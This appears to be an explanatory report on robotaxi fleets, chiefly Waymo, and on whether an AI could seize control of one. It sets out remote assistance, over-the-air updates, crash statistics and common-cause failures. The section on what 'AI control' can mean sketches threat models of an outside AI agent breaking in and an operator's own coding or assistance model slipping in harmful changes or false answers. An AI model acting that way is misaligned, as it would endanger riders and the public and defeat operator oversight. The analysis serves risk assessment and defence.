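# Could an AI system take control of a robotaxi fleet? Judging the risk, the defences and the safety record

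## How a robotaxi fleet is run and who can command it

A robotaxi is a taxi without a human driver. The passenger orders it on a phone, and the computers, sensors and software in the car, together called the automated driving system, do all of the driving. The company that runs the cars is called the operator. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States and publishes the most about its cars. Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and several Chinese companies, including Baidu, also run robotaxis.

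Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, Waymo's cars share a driving program, take their trips and maps from the same central computers (the fleet servers) and receive updates through the same wireless channel. Whoever gains control of one of these shared parts may gain control of many cars at once. Security engineers call it a compromise when someone or something without authority becomes able to read, change or command part of a system. A thief who logs in with a stolen staff password and watches the cars' camera feeds has compromised the fleet, even if he never moves a car.

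### One trip, from the order to the drop-off

Most riders order through Waymo's own app. In Austin and Atlanta they can get a Waymo only through Uber until January 2028, when Waymo leaves that partnership, and in Nashville they can use either Lyft's app or Waymo's, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. In those three cities, another company's computers can influence where a car goes.

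The order reaches Waymo's fleet servers, which pick a car, send it the pick-up point and destination, and collect data from it during the trip. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, counts such remote equipment as part of what drives the car. When it investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include software, hardware, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle".

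Inside the car, the automated driving system locates everything around it and chooses a path and a speed. It sends those choices to the base vehicle's own electronics, the computers that run the motor, brakes and steering. Waymo buys its cars from other companies, including vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and fits them with computers and sensors (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A driving decision in a Waymo car therefore passes through two companies' products before the wheels turn, whereas Tesla makes both the driving system and the vehicle.

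The system drives using stored maps and only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and times in which a car is approved to drive itself. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo's cars reach Torrance and Manhattan Beach but cannot take passengers to or from the international airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The operator sets most of these limits, and a regulator can narrow them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

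Waymo changes its cars through over-the-air updates, which deliver new software or map data by wireless link. In spring 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, Waymo tightened the weather limits and altered the maps. Every affected car had the change by April 20, according to the regulator's acknowledgement of the recall (NHTSA, 2026). A recall is a formal safety defect filing with the regulator. For robotaxis the repair is usually a software update, so nobody has to bring a car to a garage, and the company can finish the repair before it files the recall. Waymo finished updating its cars' response to police hand signals on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

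That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. The car treats an officer's raised arm as a command, but it can't check a badge and has to rely on what its sensors pick up. Bystanders have some power over the cars too. Denver police suspect one man of at least 30 egg attacks on Waymos since September and believe he used his own car and traffic cones to block some of them, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

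After a drop-off, the car drives to another rider or back to a depot, often empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). At the depot, more people handle the car. In Nashville, Lyft's Flexdrive unit maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). If a car crashes or breaks down, a special Waymo team in the United States deals with the police and arranges a tow (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

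These people and machines differ greatly in how many cars they can affect. A police officer or a person with a traffic cone can influence the cars in front of them. A depot worker has physical access to the cars in one city. The fleet servers and the update channel can reach every car in the fleet, and so can any person or program with authority over either.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

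In remote assistance, a person answers a car's question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person or program steers, brakes and accelerates the car directly. The difference matters for security because it determines what an attacker could do with a stolen login.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six said that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely, while Tesla said that its staff sometimes may. Markey's office published the replies in a single file, which opens with the letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). It analysed them in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

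Waymo's letter cites a video of an ordinary case. A remote assistant suggests a route to a car, but the car waits because its sensors have detected a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. If the assistant had been driving, the cyclist's safety would have depended on a person watching a delayed video feed. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to make remote driving dangerous.

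In normal service nobody at Waymo watches the cars one by one. When the automated driving system meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the servers match it with an agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to drawing a path around an obstacle. Agents answer in seconds, and Waymo claims in its letter that the system resolves most questions on its own before the answer arrives. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any moment for a little over 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and roughly 340 miles of driving per agent per hour, so constant supervision is impossible. How often a car needs help cannot be worked out from these figures, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

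| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Staff answer questions about the scene and suggest paths | Staff give advice and may change the car's path | Staff assess the scene and suggest paths |
| Direct control | None in normal service. A trained US team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles; Waymo reports no use outside training | As a last resort, staff may take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph | None |
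| Other powers | Staff check the cabin; the US team talks to riders and police | Staff can nudge the car forward or back, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems and change the destination | Staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see its intended actions |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | United States |

All of this comes from the companies' own letters of February and March 2026, and one outside finding conflicts with it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to Markey's office. The companies routinely say that the car will reject dangerous advice. The most likely explanation is that the driving system is good at checking whether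 a path is physically clear but much worse at checking whether what a person told it about the scene is true. If so, false answers can make a car break the law without anyone taking over the steering.

Tesla's statements are also hard to reconcile. At a Senate hearing in February, its vehicle engineering chief, Lars Moravy, testified that the controls for going, stopping and steering sit in a central layer that nobody can reach from outside the car, as Tangermann reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. On March 26 the company told Markey that remote staff can take direct control if the automated driving system grants it. These statements can both be true if the driving system decides whether outside commands reach the controls. In that case, remote staff do have a path to the steering, and it is guarded by software. Waymo's 2 mph tool is a much narrower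 form of the same access.

When a Waymo loses its link to remote staff, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, or safe stop. A car puts itself in this state when it cannot continue, usually by parking at the roadside or halting. Markey's office takes the pull-over as proof that the cars depend on remote staff, while the companies reply that the car handles the stop without help. Both are partly right, since the cars don't need a person to avoid a collision but sometimes need one to continue the trip.

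### How many cars

Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Recall filings are the best public count of the fleet, since the company has to state a number to a regulator. In February Waymo spoke of "over 3,000" cars, and a June recall limited to cars with its fifth-generation driving system covered 3,871 (NHTSA, 2026). The service grew from six US cities in February to 15 by early November.

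Waymo counts rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver in the car, including empty trips to collect a passenger. It had driven 271.3 million of them by the end of June 2026, about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Weekly mileage is less certain. Stumpf gave 4 million miles in December, the same number Waymo gave Markey in February, but weekly paid trips rose from 400,000 to over 500,000 between February and November, so 4 million is better read as a minimum. If miles grew in proportion to trips, the fleet drives about 5 million a week.

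Reports of Waymo's growth plans rely mostly on unnamed sources. According to Stumpf, Semafor reported in October that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target looks doubtful unless many finished cars are waiting in depots, because Waymo would have to put about 3,500 more cars into service in six weeks, starting from the November recall count. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo is also preparing services in about a dozen more American cities and ten other countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada.

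Other companies in the United States are far behind Waymo. InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026) reports that Uber plans 700 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027, about half of them in the United States. Uber buys or brokers cars from several makers, so its fleet will not all run the same driving program. The cars will share an ordering and dispatch system, and an intruder trying to reach as many of them as possible would start there. Tesla has carried passengers in Austin since June 2025, but Tangermann reported in early February 2026 that it had paused rides without a human safety monitor in the car. Nuro, a smaller company that supplies its driving system to carmakers, told Markey in March that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads and was operating in California, Texas and Nevada.

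In its letter, Waymo distinguishes itself from unnamed "U.S. and Chinese companies" that it says use remote driving. Although this claim comes from a competitor, an official assessing a Chinese operator should ask about remote driving first, because the answer changes what an attacker could do after breaking in.

### What "AI control" can mean

People use "AI taking control of a robotaxi fleet" to describe three different situations. In one, an AI drives each car by design, and the concern is bad driving, which crash rates measure.

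In another, an outside AI agent, or a person using one, breaks into the fleet. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent told to break into a company's network might scan its machines, write attack code, read the error messages and try again.

In the remaining situation, an AI that the operator itself uses changes the software or the commands. It doesn't need to break in or steal a password, because the operator has already given it access. A coding model might write a harmful change to the driving program that a tired engineer approves, or a model that answers the cars' requests in place of a human agent might start giving bad answers.

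Whether an AI could take control of a robotaxi fleet depends on the risks of both a break-in and a misbehaving insider. The AI that drives the cars by design matters to both, first because it leaves no driver on board to question a strange order. If someone hacked the dispatch computer of an ordinary taxi company and sent 200 drivers to the same bridge, some of them would ring the office.

The driving system is also the main safeguard against a bad instruction to a moving car. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC*, Waymo's spokesman argues that the car "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe". This is a reasonable argument if an intruder has taken over a remote assistance desk, the scenario that worries Markey most, but it fails if an intruder or an insider AI can alter the driving program, because that program decides which guidance to refuse.

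The cars in a fleet run the same program. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when many cars fail together because they share software, data, servers or an outside dependency. The flooded-lane fault was an example. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars and puts the share with the defect at 100 percent. No attack was involved, but an attacker who got a harmful change into the same program and out through the update channel could reach just as many cars.

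## How to read the crash record

Waymo's main evidence that its cars are safe is a comparison with human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than people would have had over the same distance. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know which human drivers Waymo chose for the comparison and how many actual crashes the percentage is based on.

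### Waymo's figures through June 2026

The comparison covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can work out the crash counts. If 55 fewer crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had three.

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Fewer crashes | Reduction |
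|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 357 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 841 | 82% |

The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell much less, with 88 against 169 for human drivers. This is probably because careful driving does less to prevent a car from being hit than to prevent it from hitting others.

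### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file, then divides by its mileage. For human drivers, it counts crashes in police records from the counties where it operates, then divides by state estimates of the miles people drive there. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.

Waymo then adjusts the human rate twice. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so it gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, which makes the true number about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If some of those also go unreported, which Waymo thinks likely, its figures understate the reduction in those crashes.

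Whether a benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles matters as much as the adjustments. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An operator counts its own vehicles that crash, so the second number is the fair comparison. An insurer who used the first would overstate a fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

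Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it. This avoids arguments about blame and means the count includes any rear-end collisions its cars cause by braking oddly. But the comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo while it was in traffic, because police databases treat human drivers the same way. If a Waymo stalls in a lane and two other cars collide while steering around it, Waymo's crash rate does not change.

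Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. In June 2025 the company removed the police-reported category, which had shown the smaller reduction, from its public dashboard, though the numbers can still be downloaded. Waymo (2025) explained that Californian police records omit many crashes that only damage property, so the state is hard to compare with others. The reason is fair, but the headline figures now come from the categories where Waymo does best.

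### What three crashes can show

Three is a small number, and chance alone could have made it two or six. Statisticians handle such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing *k* independent events when the long-run average is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The usual 95% range contains every true average for which the observed count would not be surprising. If the true average were 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, a fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6, a fleet would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The range is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

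This range accounts only for chance in Waymo's count. It treats the 58 as exact, though that figure is an estimate with several adjustments in it. If the right number were half as large, three crashes would be a 90% reduction, with a lower limit of 70%, which is still a big improvement on human driving. Waymo's count of three is also provisional, because the company counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and it requests those reports through public records offices. If reports confirmed two more serious crashes, the reduction would be 91%, with a range of 80% to 97%.

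The delay may also make the newest months look safer than they were. In its previous update, through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 47, which again implies three actual crashes. The figure then rose to 95% because the fleet drove another 50 million miles and Waymo added no serious crashes to the count.

City figures need even more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it counted none there. With a count of zero, the 95% range for the expected number of crashes still extends to 3.7. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, so the evidence supports a reduction of at least 63%. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9 on average, and none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta figure for serious crashes is therefore very weak evidence so far, although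 the reductions there in airbag and injury crashes rest on more events and are statistically sound.

### The insurance institute's check

The best outside test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), compared police-reportable crashes, the category that Waymo had moved off its dashboard.

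The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies file duplicates and updates, so the reports covered only 977 incidents. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving the car, or were not really crashes, such as a car touching a parking-lot gate arm. That left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

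They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo cars driving without a human driver were in 64 of these crashes.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
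| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The overall reduction of 68% has a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The Austin result is very weak evidence, though it looks alarming, because it rests on two crashes. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human one to almost four times above it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison there shows 84% fewer injury crashes.

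Injury crashes fell by 81%, a figure based on 14 crashes. The reports on another seven crashes left the severity of any injury unknown. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes people report is subjective, but they checked it against records of police involvement. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of those judged not reportable, which suggests that the sorting was sensible. But the researchers may well have counted too many Waymo crashes, since the police were not involved in about a third of the crashes judged reportable.

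The two comparisons disagree most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark puts human drivers there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the lower figure to about 1.9, but Waymo's is still more than three times as high. The correction does not explain the gap, because in Phoenix it raises Teoh and colleagues' figure from 1.33 to 1.95, which matches Waymo's. The most likely cause is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data for San Francisco also jumped in 2024, which they suspected might be an error.

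Waymo's choice is better in principle, because downtown streets are more dangerous per mile than suburban ones. But it strongly affects the result, since San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. With the institute's corrected rate for that city and Waymo's own rates for the others, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 71%, and the number avoided falls from 841 to about 440. In September Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had been spared an injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers with either set of rates, but 841 is an estimate that depends on a contested benchmark, so it cannot serve as a minimum.

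### What the record shows about deaths

The American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, there would be about 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objected early to claims that Waymo was saving lives. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. The fleet now gives ten times as many rides, so the wait is much shorter. Over a distance in which three deaths would be expected, an average driver would have none about 5% of the time. A record with no deaths would therefore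 have only just become meaningful by mid-2026.

The national rate is only a rough comparison, though, because it includes country roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. In the institute's data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's distance.

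Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. It includes them in its serious-injury category, which holds three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has counted were fatal. If none was, the 95% range stops at 3.7, below six, and Waymo could claim fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If all three were, the range would reach 8.8, and the cars might be no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes. The published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which is true. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and points to simulations instead. In its reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These are Waymo's tests of its own software, and they are weaker evidence than miles on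 the road.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a lenient benchmark in one respect, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo has a tougher standard, a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road, but it can't turn that into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead compared robotaxis in San Francisco with people who drive for a living, using Uber drivers, but Waymo had then driven only about a million driverless miles under the permit studied. The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether its streets will become safer should use the drivers it has now. A regulator deciding whether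 a particular crash was acceptable should ask what a competent, attentive driver would have done.

A related complaint is that Waymo's cars are newer than most and carry better sensors. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to test the effect of newer cars, using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, which Waymo's crash counts ignore, and the two methods agree. The sensors are part of the product, so they would make the comparison unfair only if the question were whether the software drives better than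 a person with the same equipment.

A stronger objection is that many of the cars are empty. A Waymo on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 cars in the institute's count were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all operators that file federal reports. Injuries occurred in 66% of comparable human crashes, 28% of driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes with passengers in the car. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good argument against the idea that empty cars explain the whole improvement, but the injury figures are still biased, and passengers should expect a smaller benefit than those figures imply.

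The record also covers a limited range of roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of human crashes. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so its comparison doesn't cover the freeway driving that California stopped in November. None of the five areas gets much snow. By that month Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 cities, and officials in the other ten have no local results to rely on. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quoted in its June update, thinks the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. That gives some confidence about the next city, provided its weather and roads resemble those of the first five.

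Finally, Waymo supplies most of the evidence about itself. Outsiders can check much of it, since anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage. But Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage and its descriptions of its crashes, so their work is an independent analysis of company data. A test by Jang suggests how much the descriptions can matter. He had an AI model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, the model agreed only seven times, because it tended to follow the operator's account.

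At least one operator has also withheld facts from the regulator. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully. Nothing in these sources suggests that Waymo has done the same. Hiding a serious injury from police, hospitals and insurers would be hard, but minor crashes and total mileage are easier to misreport.

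### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Most other operators have no crash rate, so readers can't judge whether their crash counts are high or low. They must report crashes, but no federal rule requires them to report miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Zoox had 53 incidents in the institute's sample, ten of them serious enough that a person might have called the police. The institute's tables attribute every crash without a driver on board to Waymo or Cruise, so nearly all of Zoox's ten must have happened with a driver on board, and they provide almost no evidence of how a Zoox drives alone. Tesla doesn't appear as a robotaxi operator in the sample because the data end in December 2024 and Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025. Federal files contain many crashes of Tesla cars with driver assistance,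 but a person is responsible for the driving in those cars, so the reports can't be used as a robotaxi record. The American reporting system doesn't cover Baidu's service in China.

Jang worked around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crash each group has. Crashes involving a turn across oncoming traffic and crashes involving one vehicle alone each made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars struck the car in front about once for every eight times another car struck them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one by construction. With Waymo removed, the driverless ratio was one to seven, with a range from zero to almost one to two. This is mild evidence that other companies' cars also tend to be the ones hit, but it doesn't establish whether they crash more often than people.

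Cruise is the main reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence of a competitor's safety. It ran driverless cars on some of the same streets as Waymo, and Teoh and colleagues judged it the main or possible main contributor in 22% of its reportable driverless crashes, against 16% for Waymo. It stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. An official considering Tesla, Zoox or Baidu should ask for monthly mileage in each city, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, before discussing safety percentages. At first, the mileage may be too low to show much about safety. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 0.4 serious crashes over Nuro's 1.7 million autonomous miles.

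Jang describes two traps for anyone working directly with the federal files. The first is that companies label the type of operator differently. When a car drives itself, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote", so a search for "none" returns Waymo's crashes and almost nobody else's. The "remote" label also covers both remote driving and remote assistance, so the files can't be used to work out how often someone at a distance was steering. The second trap is that towing is a poor measure of how bad a crash was, because operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did.

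### Crash rates and attacks

All of these comparisons measure ordinary driving, in which nobody is trying to make the cars crash. A Poisson range also treats each crash as a separate accident, so three crashes in 271 million miles can be used to estimate how many will happen in the next 271 million. An intruder with control of a shared system could cause many crashes in the same minute, and the past rate can't be used to predict that.

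The crash record gives some support to Waymo's claim that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance, because it shows how well the driving program avoids collisions. But a version that an intruder had altered would have no driving record. Waymo's figures pool every software version it has run without a driver since 2020, so even an accidental fault in this week's update would barely change the average until it had hurt people.

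The years without a known fleet takeover don't show that the risk is low either. Drivers run red lights at a fairly steady rate, but attackers wait until they have found a weakness and have a reason to use it. A fleet of 4,488 cars is a more attractive target than the few dozen that Waymo once ran, so attackers had less to gain in the earlier years. The damage could also be large compared with the safety benefit so far. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars have avoided 55 serious crashes since they began driving without a human driver. An intruder who made one car in 80 cause a serious crash would cancel that benefit in a day.

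## Failures that hit many cars at once

Cars that fail independently of one another almost never fail in large numbers at the same moment. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. One car stalls in an average hour. The Poisson distribution puts the chance of ten or more stalling in the same hour at about 1 in 9 million:

P(10 or more) = 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/9!) ≈ 0.00000011

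A fleet that ran day and night would have such an hour about once in a thousand years.

If the cars also share one fault that stops all 1,000 of them for an hour once a year, the average rises from 1 stall an hour to only 1.11, which an official reading annual totals could easily miss. But an hour with ten or more stalled cars now happens every year instead of every thousand years. Totals are therefore a poor guide to common-cause failures, and an official needs to know when and where the failures happened and what the cars had in common.

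Waymo's cars had five such failures in 2025 and 2026. None involved an attack.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Videos showed several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

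Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the driving system also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it has read the scene correctly. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and a backlog delayed the answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion (Hoodline, 2025).

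Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose Waymo had about 70 agents, as it did in February 2026, and each took 30 seconds per request. They could answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed too, so the backlog may not be the whole explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had come within five hours and each had needed a check, there would have been about 23 requests a minute, well within the capacity of 70 agents working at that speed. So either the requests were much more bunched, or they took longer to answer, or poor connections held them up. The cause matters because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't help a car that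 has lost its connection.

Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the driving system and the remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended service in the city, and service was running again on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In between, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo also promised an update that would give every car more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce the number of requests, but if the outage information were wrong, all the cars could make the same mistake.

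### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and passed close to students getting off. The regulator opened an investigation in October, reasoning that a fleet driving about 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

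School districts soon reported more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Austin's district documented 19, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's district had counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

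Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025, in its report to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its cars already had a feature that made them move if they were holding up a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. The release changed how the driving system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo said the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

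The fault affected all 3,067 cars that could drive without a human. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's first known case came on September 22. Trying the release on a few cars first might not have caught the fault. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it between September 25 and November 14. The fleet drove 2 million miles a week, so that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A one-week trial on 5% of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles and have about an 8% chance of producing a citation. Engineers can find unreported cases in the cars' own data, but even if there were five times as many cases as citations, the trial would have about a one-in-three chance of including one.

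Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule. The correction reached all the cars between November 5 and 17, and Waymo filed the recall on December 10. The company reported no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

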